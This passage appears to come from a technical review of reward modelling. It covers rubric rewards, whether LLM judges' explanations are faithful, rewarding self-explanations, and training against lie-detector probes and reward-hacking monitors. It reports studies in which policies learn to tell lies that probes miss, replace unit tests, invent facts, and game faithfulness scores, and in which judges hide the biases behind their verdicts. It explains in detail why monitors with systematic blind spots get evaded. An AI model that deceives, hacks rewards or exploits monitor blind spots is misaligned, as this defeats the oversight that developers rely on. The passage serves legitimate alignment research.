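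These results show that better rubrics produce better policies, but they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept. Their training also lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), whereas the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw on HealthBench began after step 200. Training policies on repaired rubrics for several hundred steps would be a better test.

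### Whether the failures were easier to diagnose

None of these experiments directly compared a rubric with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so they can't settle which is harder to game. They do show that readable criteria help explain a failure once somebody knows it has happened. Separate verdicts show which criterion a reply missed, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, while an overall preference does not.

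Mahmoud and colleagues needed verdicts on individual criteria to sort the judges' mistakes into three kinds and to discover that the policy had gained mostly on disclaimers and lists of facts. Yang, Guo and colleagues used them to see what dropout had preserved. In science, the stronger judge passed 56% of the criteria requiring comparisons when training had used dropout, and 42% when it had not. A single score would have hidden both findings. A careful reader could also have noticed the error in the ivermectin criterion before training.

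Readable criteria were much less useful for noticing that anything was wrong. The agent in CHERRL noticed by comparing replies over time, but the other studies relied on a stronger judge, physicians' criteria or graders without the rubric. Reviewers can only read the criteria that were written, so they can miss problems those criteria don't cover. Judged by its rubrics alone, the medical policy with the strong judge was a success, since it went from satisfying 29% of the criteria to 43%.

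## Whether a reward model's explanation is the real reason for its score

Developers use a reward model's explanations to decide whether to change the reward. If an explanation suggests that a reply scored well for its accuracy, a developer may leave the reward alone. If it suggests that the reply scored well for its length, the developer may reduce the weight on length. A wrong explanation makes these decisions useless or harmful, and developers may not notice the mistake until they have trained a policy on the reward.

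### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a reward model's score is faithful if it identifies what determined the score, and plausible if it sounds like a good reason. Suppose a response scored higher only because it was longer. Citing its length would be faithful, even though length is a bad reason for a higher score, while citing its accurate dates would be plausible but unfaithful. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

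Experiments give only a partial answer, because a complete account of a score would cover every activation in the network, which nobody could read. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, notes that researchers don't agree on a definition of faithfulness. It instead tests two properties that can be checked from a model's text: whether the reasoning and the answer take the same position, and whether changing the reasoning changes the answer.

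### Three tests on a judge that likes length

Suppose two judges each give a 200-word reply 7 out of 10, and both write that it earned this for accuracy. In fact judge A rewards accuracy and length, and judge B rewards only length. Researchers who don't know this make three more versions of the reply and get these scores (all invented):

| Version of the reply | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 200 words | 7 | 7 |
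| One false date, 200 words | 5 | 7 |
| Accurate, padded to 400 words | 9 | 9 |
| One false date, padded to 400 words | 7 | 9 |

The most direct test is to change the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the score changes. Judge A takes off 2 points for the false date and judge B takes off none, so only judge A's explanation passes. But judge A also adds 2 points for padding, which its explanation leaves out. Researchers will discover this only if they think to vary length too.

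They can also remove a feature inside the model. If they find the direction in the activations that tracks length and cancel its effect, both judges' scores for the padded replies should fall. This avoids rewriting the text, but it depends on finding the right feature. Removing part of a network may also make it behave in ways it never would otherwise.

A third test is whether the explanation helps someone predict new scores. A reader who believed either judge's explanation would expect padding to make no difference and the accurate short reply to score higher than the padded one with the false date. Judge A scores those two replies equally and judge B scores the false one higher, so both explanations fail. The test needs a comparison group that hasn't seen the explanation, because some readers will already know that judges often give long replies higher scores.

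A test for length bias must also use padding that adds no content, since a longer reply may deserve a higher score for being more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested filler and completeness separately. When the extra text was filler, three of five judges preferred the longer reply, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude preferred the shorter one. When the shorter reply had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one. Because judges respond differently to filler, a developer has to test the one in use.

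In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied the first test to legal verdicts. They kept the case facts the same, replaced the statute or precedent the model had named with an unrelated one, and read the model's developing verdict from its hidden states. They concluded that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The problem persisted in larger models and in one built for legal reasoning. Five of the models, however, followed an instruction hidden in the case facts 73% to 96% of the time.

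### Judges that write their reasons first

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a rationale comparing two replies and then gives a verdict. The verdict may not follow from the rationale, even though the rationale comes first.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this by falsely labelling one reply in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapping the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The table shows by how many percentage points the swap changed the share of pairs in which a judge picked the first reply, and how many of the judge's rationales mentioned the dates.

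| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Mentions | Shift, stories | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories shifted by 71 points, but its rationales never mentioned the dates. Labels that attributed a reply to a human, an expert or a language model also changed verdicts, and the rationales hardly ever mentioned the labels either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found the same pattern. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when they judged factual answers, but their verdicts shifted as much as those of judges that didn't, so mentioning a bias does not remove it. All these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

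A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one by an older program. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which was which, the judges' rationales shifted towards the false labels, even in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Their remedy makes the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before it states a preference. The judge can't edit these notes afterwards and must score from them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much steadier, but it doesn't guarantee faithful notes, because a judge that sees a label while taking notes can still choose quotations to suit the label.

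### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared choosing between two replies with solving mathematics problems, and found that judges often chose the right reply but justified it with a flawed critique. A judge choosing between two replies will be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model rarely reaches the right answer in mathematics by invalid reasoning because so many wrong answers are possible.

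*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's rationale with a reference rationale and checked whether the judge had identified the deciding factor, such as a factual error. The figures below are for HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose rationale Gemini rejected.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Of these, wrong reasons |
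|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, a specialised reward model | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges are almost equally accurate but give very different reasons. Lai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of the last two judges. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

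Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with those written by human experts. They split each expert's comments into separate points, asked 19 models for their five main reasons, and counted how many of the expert's points each model found. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark could not earn credit more than once.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right reply. O3 noticed that the other reply broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the expert's four points. O3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and its statement that it was under 100 characters, and matched none of the expert's points. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found almost 50%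 fewer of the experts' points. The best models found only about 40% of them.

Both teams found that training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the share of expert points that the judge found fell from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judge had picked a winner first and then looked for things to praise. Training that rewards only the verdict does not reward the extra work of checking the details.

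Both studies addressed this by rewarding a judge only when its verdict and its reasons were both good. The share of expert points the judge found rose to 37%, and its average score on two benchmarks was 4 to 6 points higher than with verdict-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge learned to write good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them.

Among the 14-billion-parameter judges, the better judge also produced a better policy. Lai and colleagues' starting policy averaged 53.9 over eight tests. Training it with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone raised the average to 59.4, and training it with one that had also learned from reasons raised it to 61.7. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy did slightly worse than one trained with the original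 judge.

However, neither study measured faithfulness. They measured whether a judge gives the reasons a good judge would give, which is closer to plausibility. A judge could copy the expert's reasons and still decide by the replies' length, or it could decide for a sound reason the expert never mentioned. Most of Lai and colleagues' reference rationales are also after-the-fact justifications, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for two of the three test sets after seeing the right verdict. Gemini then graded every judge, including itself, against the references and scored best, with wrong reasons in under 6% of its correct verdicts. The results for policies are more persuasive because they don't depend on Gemini's opinion of a rationale. They suggest that training a judge to find the real fault in a reply makes it a better judge, whether or not its rationale accurately describes how it decided.

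In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) check whether each rationale is valid and supports its verdict, without using reference rationales. They then train the judge to prefer the better of two rationales that reach the same correct verdict. This raised the share of pairs that judges got right whichever reply came first by up to 14.8 points. No rationale would cite the order of the replies, so this gain is better evidence that the verdicts came to depend on the replies themselves than agreement with an expert would be.

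### Leakage and mislabelled concepts

In a reward model with named scores, those scores determine the reward, but a name can misdescribe what its score measures.

One reason a reward model's explanation can be wrong is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries unrelated information. Suppose annotators like a confident tone, but none of the model's named concepts covers tone. A model such as CB-RM, which learns its concepts and preferences together, can predict preferences better by raising the coherence score of confident replies. If that score rises by 0.2 and coherence has a weight of 2, the reward rises by 0.4, which is enough to raise the predicted chance that annotators prefer the reply from 50% to about 60%. The coherence score may still rank most pairs correctly for coherence, so testing its accuracy could miss the leak. Researchers could detect it by changing only a reply's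 tone and checking whether the coherence score changes.

Freezing the concept scores before the model learns any preferences, as ArmoRM does, prevents this. But freezing doesn't help if the labels contain the same mistake. If raters gave confident replies higher marks for correctness, the model will learn to score confidence as part of correctness.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, studied wrong concept labels in image classifiers, which reduced performance by as much as 25%. Their solution, which borrows from DPO, has the model sample its own label and assumes only that the recorded label is better than the sampled one. If the two match, there is no update. On average, this multiplies the usual update by the probability that the model gives to the label that was not recorded. The update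 is therefore half the usual size when the model is undecided, but only a tenth smaller than usual when the model is 90% sure that the recorded label is wrong.

The method beat ordinary training on three datasets, with and without added errors. It should help most with scattered mistakes. If a labelling model makes a consistent mistake, such as labelling every confident reply as honest, no training method can distinguish that mistake from the definition of honesty.

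### Labels on sparse features

In SARM, the reward is a sum of feature contributions, so removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. The removal test therefore always succeeds, whether or not the feature's label is right. An autoencoder attached to an ordinary reward model has the further problem that it only approximates the activations, so the score may depend on something it leaves out.

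Researchers usually check a label by giving it to a language model and asking which new texts will activate the feature. The results can overstate how well the label fits, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature labelled "medical warnings" is active in 100 of 10,000 replies. The language model correctly picks 90 of these, but also wrongly picks 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. It would score 92.5% on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, yet only 15% of the 585 replies it picks activate the feature. Changing the feature's weight would therefore not affect the scores of most replies that seem to contain medical warnings.

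A label can also predict a feature's activations well and still mislead about their effect. For example, a developer who trusted the label on SAFER's top feature and penalised that feature for promoting harm would have penalised the safer replies. Reading a network's ordinary neurons rather than autoencoder features would avoid the autoencoder's approximation, but developers would still have to check whether each label predicts activations and whether it describes their effect correctly.

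### What happens when explanations earn reward

Developers can also reward a policy for explaining its own answers, but they could easily end up rewarding persuasive explanations instead of good ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model normally receives only text, so it cannot distinguish an honest explanation from a fluent rationalisation.

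Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much an explanation is worth. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers kept the answer the same and added a short justification by GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the judges accepted:

| | Answer alone | Answer with a plain justification |
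|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers | 57.6% | 70.3% |

If the judges' acceptance were the reward, a policy would gain 17 to 19 points by getting the answer right and 11 to 13 by adding a justification, true or false, which is much easier. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because they also accepted more correct answers, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

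Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than plain justifications, so a policy could benefit without learning manipulation. Text that looked like an explanation but had no relevant content did not help, so the judges were responding to the content of the argument. The weakness is not universal, since two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given a justification. The study did not train any policies, and the shortcut might be harder for a real policy to learn than these averages suggest.

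One remedy is to give the reward model a causal attribution, which is an estimate of what actually influenced the policy's answer, along with the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) uses this method to reduce reward hacking in explanations. The reward model can look for mismatches between the explanation and the attribution, but this check is reliable only if the attribution is accurate.

### Rewarding explanations that predict decisions

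Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, reward an explanation if it lets a reader work out what an agent decided. Their explanation model is given the situation, such as a position in the game StarCraft II or an exam question, but not the decision. Three other language models then use the explanation to estimate how likely each possible decision is. The reward depends on the probability they give to the actual decision, and each sentence gets credit for the change it makes to that probability.

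The three models' estimates are noisy, so the team trained another network, a rectified flow, to smooth them. It learns to turn random noise into realistic estimates, and the team used the average of several as the reward. With this reward, GPT-4o inferred the right StarCraft decision from 76% of the explanations, compared with 64% when the team used the raw estimates. On mathematics questions the figures were 80% and 69%. Forty-five people also read three mathematics examples each and inferred 89% of the decisions, compared with 64% for the best rival method. Explanations could give the decision away by stating it outright, but when the team masked any such statement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points.

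These explanations are informative, but they may not be faithful. The explanation model never examines the agent's internals. On an exam question, it can solve the problem itself and explain its own solution. Readers will then correctly predict the agent's answer whenever the agent is right, even if the agent guessed. A harder test would change the question and ask readers how the agent would respond, since an explanation that describes the wrong mechanism should lead them to wrong predictions.

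### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, come closer to rewarding faithfulness itself. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a small addition. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. The second version adds the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, the added word changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention that word.

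Let $I$ be 1 if the addition changed the answer, and $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the addition. The reward is 1 when $I = M$ and 0 otherwise. A model therefore gets no reward if it hides an influence or claims one that didn't exist. Half of the examples have $I = 1$, so a model that always or never mentions the addition gets an average reward of only 0.5.

The final measure is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset. Suppose 50 of 100 additions changed the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the others. Then

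$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6$$

Before training, the correlation was near zero for both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. After GRPO training on random added words, it reached 0.54 and 0.40. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.66 and 0.61. If the two kinds of error are equally common, 0.66 means that the explanations were right about the addition 83% of the time. (The paper prints the same two figures for hints when it reports a different experiment, in which models only answered yes or no to whether an addition had influenced them, so one pair may be an error.)

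The skill carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of additions. Llama trained on random words reached 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer. A model that had learned a general ability to report its own reasons should have done better.

Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the original model's answers and kept those labels throughout training, even though the model was changing. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the original model's answers or the trained model's. If it used the original's, the explanations describe the model as it was before training. If it used the trained model's, some of the improvement may have come from answers shifting to fit the labels, as the team acknowledges. Recomputing the labels at every training step would resolve this.

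### Gaming a faithfulness score

Cheah and colleagues checked for two kinds of cheating. Their models did not copy more of the question to make sure they mentioned the addition, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they judged that the addition had no effect. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention the addition by accident. The explanations therefore became more accurate about one planted factor but may have become less informative about everything else. The reward also covers only that factor, so in the example with two judges, a judge that reported the influence of a planted word could still leave out the influence of length.

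Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a more serious weakness in another faithfulness reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The reward was

$$r = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut off partway. The idea is that a decision that depends on the reasoning should change when some of the reasoning is missing.

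The bonus did not increase even the dependence it rewarded. Mendi and Bent then replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed more decisions than cutting the reasoning off. The format was probably the cause. Without any reasoning, the original model spoke in 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. Disturbing the reasoning in any way pushed the model back towards speaking, whatever the reasoning said. A policy could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning without using its content.

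Meanwhile, the explanations looked better. The share that named the correct reason for speaking, such as a factual error in the conversation, rose from 38% to 47%, though training for correct decisions alone had already raised it to 43%. The other tests showed no gain in faithfulness, but anyone who only read the explanations would have thought the faithfulness reward was working.

Mendi and Bent recommend comparing cut-off reasoning with filler, so that the score measures only the effect of the content. With that control, they found that the original model's reasoning had a modest influence on its decisions. They also recommend repeating each training run, because their results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards.

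A better-designed score may still measure only one aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models on one faithfulness test at a time and measured the effect on others. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a test that paraphrases the reasoning changed its score by only 0.002 on a test based on the model's parameters, which is indistinguishable from zero. Developers who reward explanations for passing one test would therefore need a held-out test of a different kind.

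## Whether training with an internal detector changes conduct or only the readings

A deception probe's readings can fall during training because the policy lies less or because its lies no longer trigger the probe. Several teams have tested which happens on tasks where they could check the truth without the probe. The trained policies ranged from mostly honest to lying almost all the time without being caught, sometimes within the same study.

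### A lie detector that helps to label the data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies an indirect use, in which a probe influences only the preference labels. Careful reviewers are expensive, and cheaper ones may prefer a pleasant lie because they don't recognise it as a lie. A developer could therefore train a probe on a small set of replies that experts have checked, run it on all the other replies, and pay experts to review only the ones it flags. Cundy and Gleave call this method SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors).

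DolusChat, a dataset made for this test, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, one truthful reply and one deceptive reply. In one example, an assistant for a smartphone app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive reply denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

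The experiment had four stages:

1. Train the detector. This was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples.

2. Label the other examples. A formula stood in for the reviewers. It gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1, and converted these into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beat it 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which is a slip.)

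3. Train the policy. Some policies learned directly from the labelled pairs through DPO. For others, the team trained a reward model on the pairs and then used GRPO.

4. Check the policy's own replies. GPT-4o classified them as truthful or deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The rewards deliberately make an undetected lie worth more than the truth, so an honest policy doesn't get the highest possible score. The experiment tests whether training finds the lies that would score higher. Three of the trained policies show how much the results varied:

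| Training method | Lies detected during labelling | Trained policy's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the data. With DPO, it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its replies, often because the background facts said that somebody was forcing the assistant to lie, so DPO's 15% lie rate is only a modest improvement. The GRPO policy with the best detector clearly became more honest.

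The detector used in training missed nearly all of the deceptive GRPO policies' lies. Many still got higher readings than truthful replies, so a developer could have caught those by lowering the detector's threshold, but this would also have flagged more honest replies.

### Why accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty matter

Suppose the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies. The average reward for a lie is then

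$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

A truthful reply earns a reward of 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, indiscriminate lies would earn 0.29 on average, yet the policy lied in 93% of its replies because it had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

The policy could learn this only from the reward model, which had to learn it from examples of undetected lies. With about 60,000 lies in the data, a detector that catches 57% leaves roughly 26,000 such examples, while one that catches 95% leaves 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the exact reward values instead of the choices. It recognised about 55% of the undetected lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when the rate was 88%. They doubt this is the whole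 explanation, because the policies' share of lies fell much more sharply between those two detection rates, from about 90% to about 25%.

Policies trained with the second reward model, which had better information than the ordinary one, needed a detection rate about 15 points higher before they became honest. A more capable reward model could therefore make the method riskier, because the model would need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses.

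Exploration matters because a policy has to write an undetected lie before training can reinforce it. Under GRPO, the policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored them all. DPO trains the policy on fixed pairs of replies and never scores its own attempts. The policy seems to learn mostly how often the labels favour lies overall, which ranges from 12% when the detector catches every lie to 73% when it catches none. DPO policies lied gradually more often as the detection rate fell, much as this would predict.

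The KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that seldom lied. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO policies with a weak penalty ($\beta$ below 0.05) told undetected lies in about 90% of their replies. As $\beta$ increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. At a detection rate of 91%, the penalty made much less difference, probably because the reward model had too few undetected lies to learn from.

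DolusChat also understates how many expert checks a detector could save, because half of its replies are lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would send 48,600 of the 120,000 replies to experts. Checking that many replies at random would also make lying earn less reward on average than honesty. If only 1% of replies were lies, the same detector would send fewer than 2% of replies to experts and catch 80% of the lies, while the same number of random checks would catch fewer than 2%.

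Developers could avoid expert review by rejecting every flagged reply, whether or not it is true. In preliminary tests of this version, called SOLiD-Defer, most policies were honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%. Lying increased again above 90%, where the detector flagged many honest replies.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

A larger model might make a better lie detector, but it might also make a reward model better at learning the detector's weaknesses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested which effect was stronger, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty throughout so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

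At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama policy's replies and 14% of the largest's. This decline with model size was clear at detection rates of 80% and above, but less certain at lower rates, where it depended on a single run of the largest model. The Qwen results were similar but noisier.

The detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, so a rate of 14% may seem surprisingly high. One possible reason is that the team used the same threshold to count undetected lies in every experiment, and it was higher than the threshold used for labelling at high detection rates. Some of the lies counted as undetected may therefore have triggered the detector used in training.

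Better detectors also didn't account for all of the improvement with size. At detection rates of 80% and below, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, which should have made the policies less honest. But larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty kept the policies close to them. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the team found no significant difference between the effects of the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies. The trend is encouraging, but it may not hold for a large model that starts out dishonest, or one that training moves much further from its reference.

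The method had more trouble with unfamiliar data. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and have to train the detector on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the share of honest DolusChat replies that different detectors wrongly flagged when they caught 90% of the lies:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (questions that put a model under pressure to lie) | 3.7% | 43–67% |
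| TrueFalseFacts (612 simple statements) | 14% | – |

The policies trained with unfamiliar detectors were about as honest as the others, especially at high detection rates, so the mismatch mainly increased the cost of expert review. The source of the text also mattered. When set to a high detection rate, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the honest replies written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

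Rejecting flagged replies automatically would avoid the cost of reviewing them. The team tried this with a detector that wrongly flagged up to about half of honest replies and found no increase in lying, whereas Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests had found one. The team did not measure the policies' broader capabilities, so the study doesn't show whether rejecting so many honest replies makes a policy less useful.

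Both studies also used lies that anyone could detect by reading the background facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that probes would have a greater advantage over text-reading judges when the relevant information is hidden. Results on DolusChat therefore provide little evidence about the kind of deception that developers most need a probe to detect.

### Penalties inside the reward

SOLiD uses its detector only once, before the reward model is trained. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used detectors throughout GRPO and lowered the reward of each reply the detectors flagged. Their probes read the policy's own activations, which change during training, instead of those of a frozen copy. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered without written reasoning. They did ten training runs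 per condition, each with the data in a different order.

Each of their three tasks has a flaw in its reward, which the policy learned to exploit without any prompting:

| Task | Reward | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the tests |
| Medical questions that include the patient's own guess | 1 for agreeing with a physician, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreeing with wrong guesses |
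| One-paragraph biographies | Scores for correctness, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

In the last two tasks, a good honest reply would have earned more than the hack, but the policy learned the hack anyway.

Most of the detailed experiments used the programming task, where every run without a detector ended in hacking. The team counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or if correct solutions nearly disappeared. They tried two detectors, a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception and a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters. A flagged reply lost 3 points, the full value of passing the tests. Most runs still ended in hacking with either detector.

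### Why accuracy before training predicted little

The team compared these detectors with simulated ones, which they made by randomly flipping some of the replies' correct labels to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved programming skill at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

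The likely reason is that real detectors make systematic mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of hacks. One misses them at random, so every kind of hack gets caught nine times out of ten. The other catches most kinds every time but always misses one kind, which makes up 10% of hacks at the start. Hacks earn 3.5 points when missed and 0.5 when caught, so under either detector an average hack earns

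$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

No kind of hack earns an average reward above 0.8 if the detector misses hacks at random. But if the detector always misses one kind, that kind earns 3.5 every time, and training makes it more common until it accounts for nearly all hacks. A detector that was 90% accurate at the start then catches almost nothing.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes the same result in tasks where a detector can recognise some hacks but not others. Policies penalised for the detectable hacks ended up with a high rate of undetectable ones.

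A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well policies trained against it performed. Qwen3 235B classified 86% of programming replies correctly and GLM 5.1 classified 85%, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 solved 12.7%. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

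Explanatory text could also sway judges. As the judge, Qwen3 was more likely to miss hacks that came with certain kinds of explanation, even though its instructions warned it not to trust a reply's description of itself. These kinds of explanation became more common when a policy trained against Qwen3. The correlations were weak, and some other kinds of explanation made the judge more accurate.

The judges' mistakes also overlapped. In three runs where the policy trained against Qwen3, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues gave the same replies to three judges not used in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who kept one of them as a held-out check would have lost much of its value without training on it. Kokotajlo's rule against training on anything similar to the held-out measure would therefore exclude training against one language-model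 judge and holding out another, at least among these four.

### How strong the penalty should be

A penalty has to make a hack earn less than an honest attempt. At the start, the policy solved about 20% of the programming problems, so an honest attempt earned about $0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.1$ points. If a perfect detector subtracted only 1.5 points from every hack, a hack would still earn 2. With the full penalty of 3 points, a hack would earn 0.5, less than an honest attempt. In the experiments, penalties of 1.5 points failed to stop hacking, and the policy didn't need to evade the detector to keep doing it.

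A very strong penalty causes a different problem. Real detectors also flag honest replies, so a larger penalty can make avoiding the detector more valuable than solving the task. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative strength by dividing its average size by that of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. Higher ratios went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also, much more weakly, with larger falls in the probe's readings of the same text.

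The most extreme penalty rose in proportion to the probe's reading, up to 6 points. Nearly every reply lost some reward, and the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct solution. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped hacking but also stopped solving problems, and instead wrote useless replies with low readings.

Easier problems can reduce the need for such strong penalties. When the policy could solve about half of the training problems at the start, an honest attempt was worth about 2 points instead of 1.1. Even without a detector, only 60% of runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the harder problems. When hacking did occur, it began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training time on the easier problems produced almost no further change, so they had not merely delayed the hacking. This supports Nanda's expectation that training on internals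 works best when honest replies can also earn a high reward.

### Dropping flagged replies

Developers can also leave flagged replies out of the update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. In the earlier example of four replies with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where the detector flags the first, the algorithm would then compare only the other three. The table sets the resulting advantages, before division by the standard deviation, beside those under a penalty of 1:

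| | Reply 1 (flagged) | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Screening | None | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Screening stops training from rewarding the flagged reply but doesn't discourage it. If the second reply is a hack that the detector missed, both methods reinforce it about equally.

With a probe, screening prevented the shift in activations that sometimes accompanied penalties, but some policies still learned to write hacks that the probe missed. With a judge, screening had no advantage over penalties.

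Even when the team used the correct labels to remove every hack from training, hacking took over in four of ten runs. They had defined a hack as a reply that replaced the tests and failed the real ones, so replies that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. The policy learned from these replies to replace the tests, and then did so when it couldn't solve the problem. Screening therefore needs a detector that also flags behaviour leading up to a hack, even if this removes some correct solutions.

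### Whether a reward penalty affects the activations

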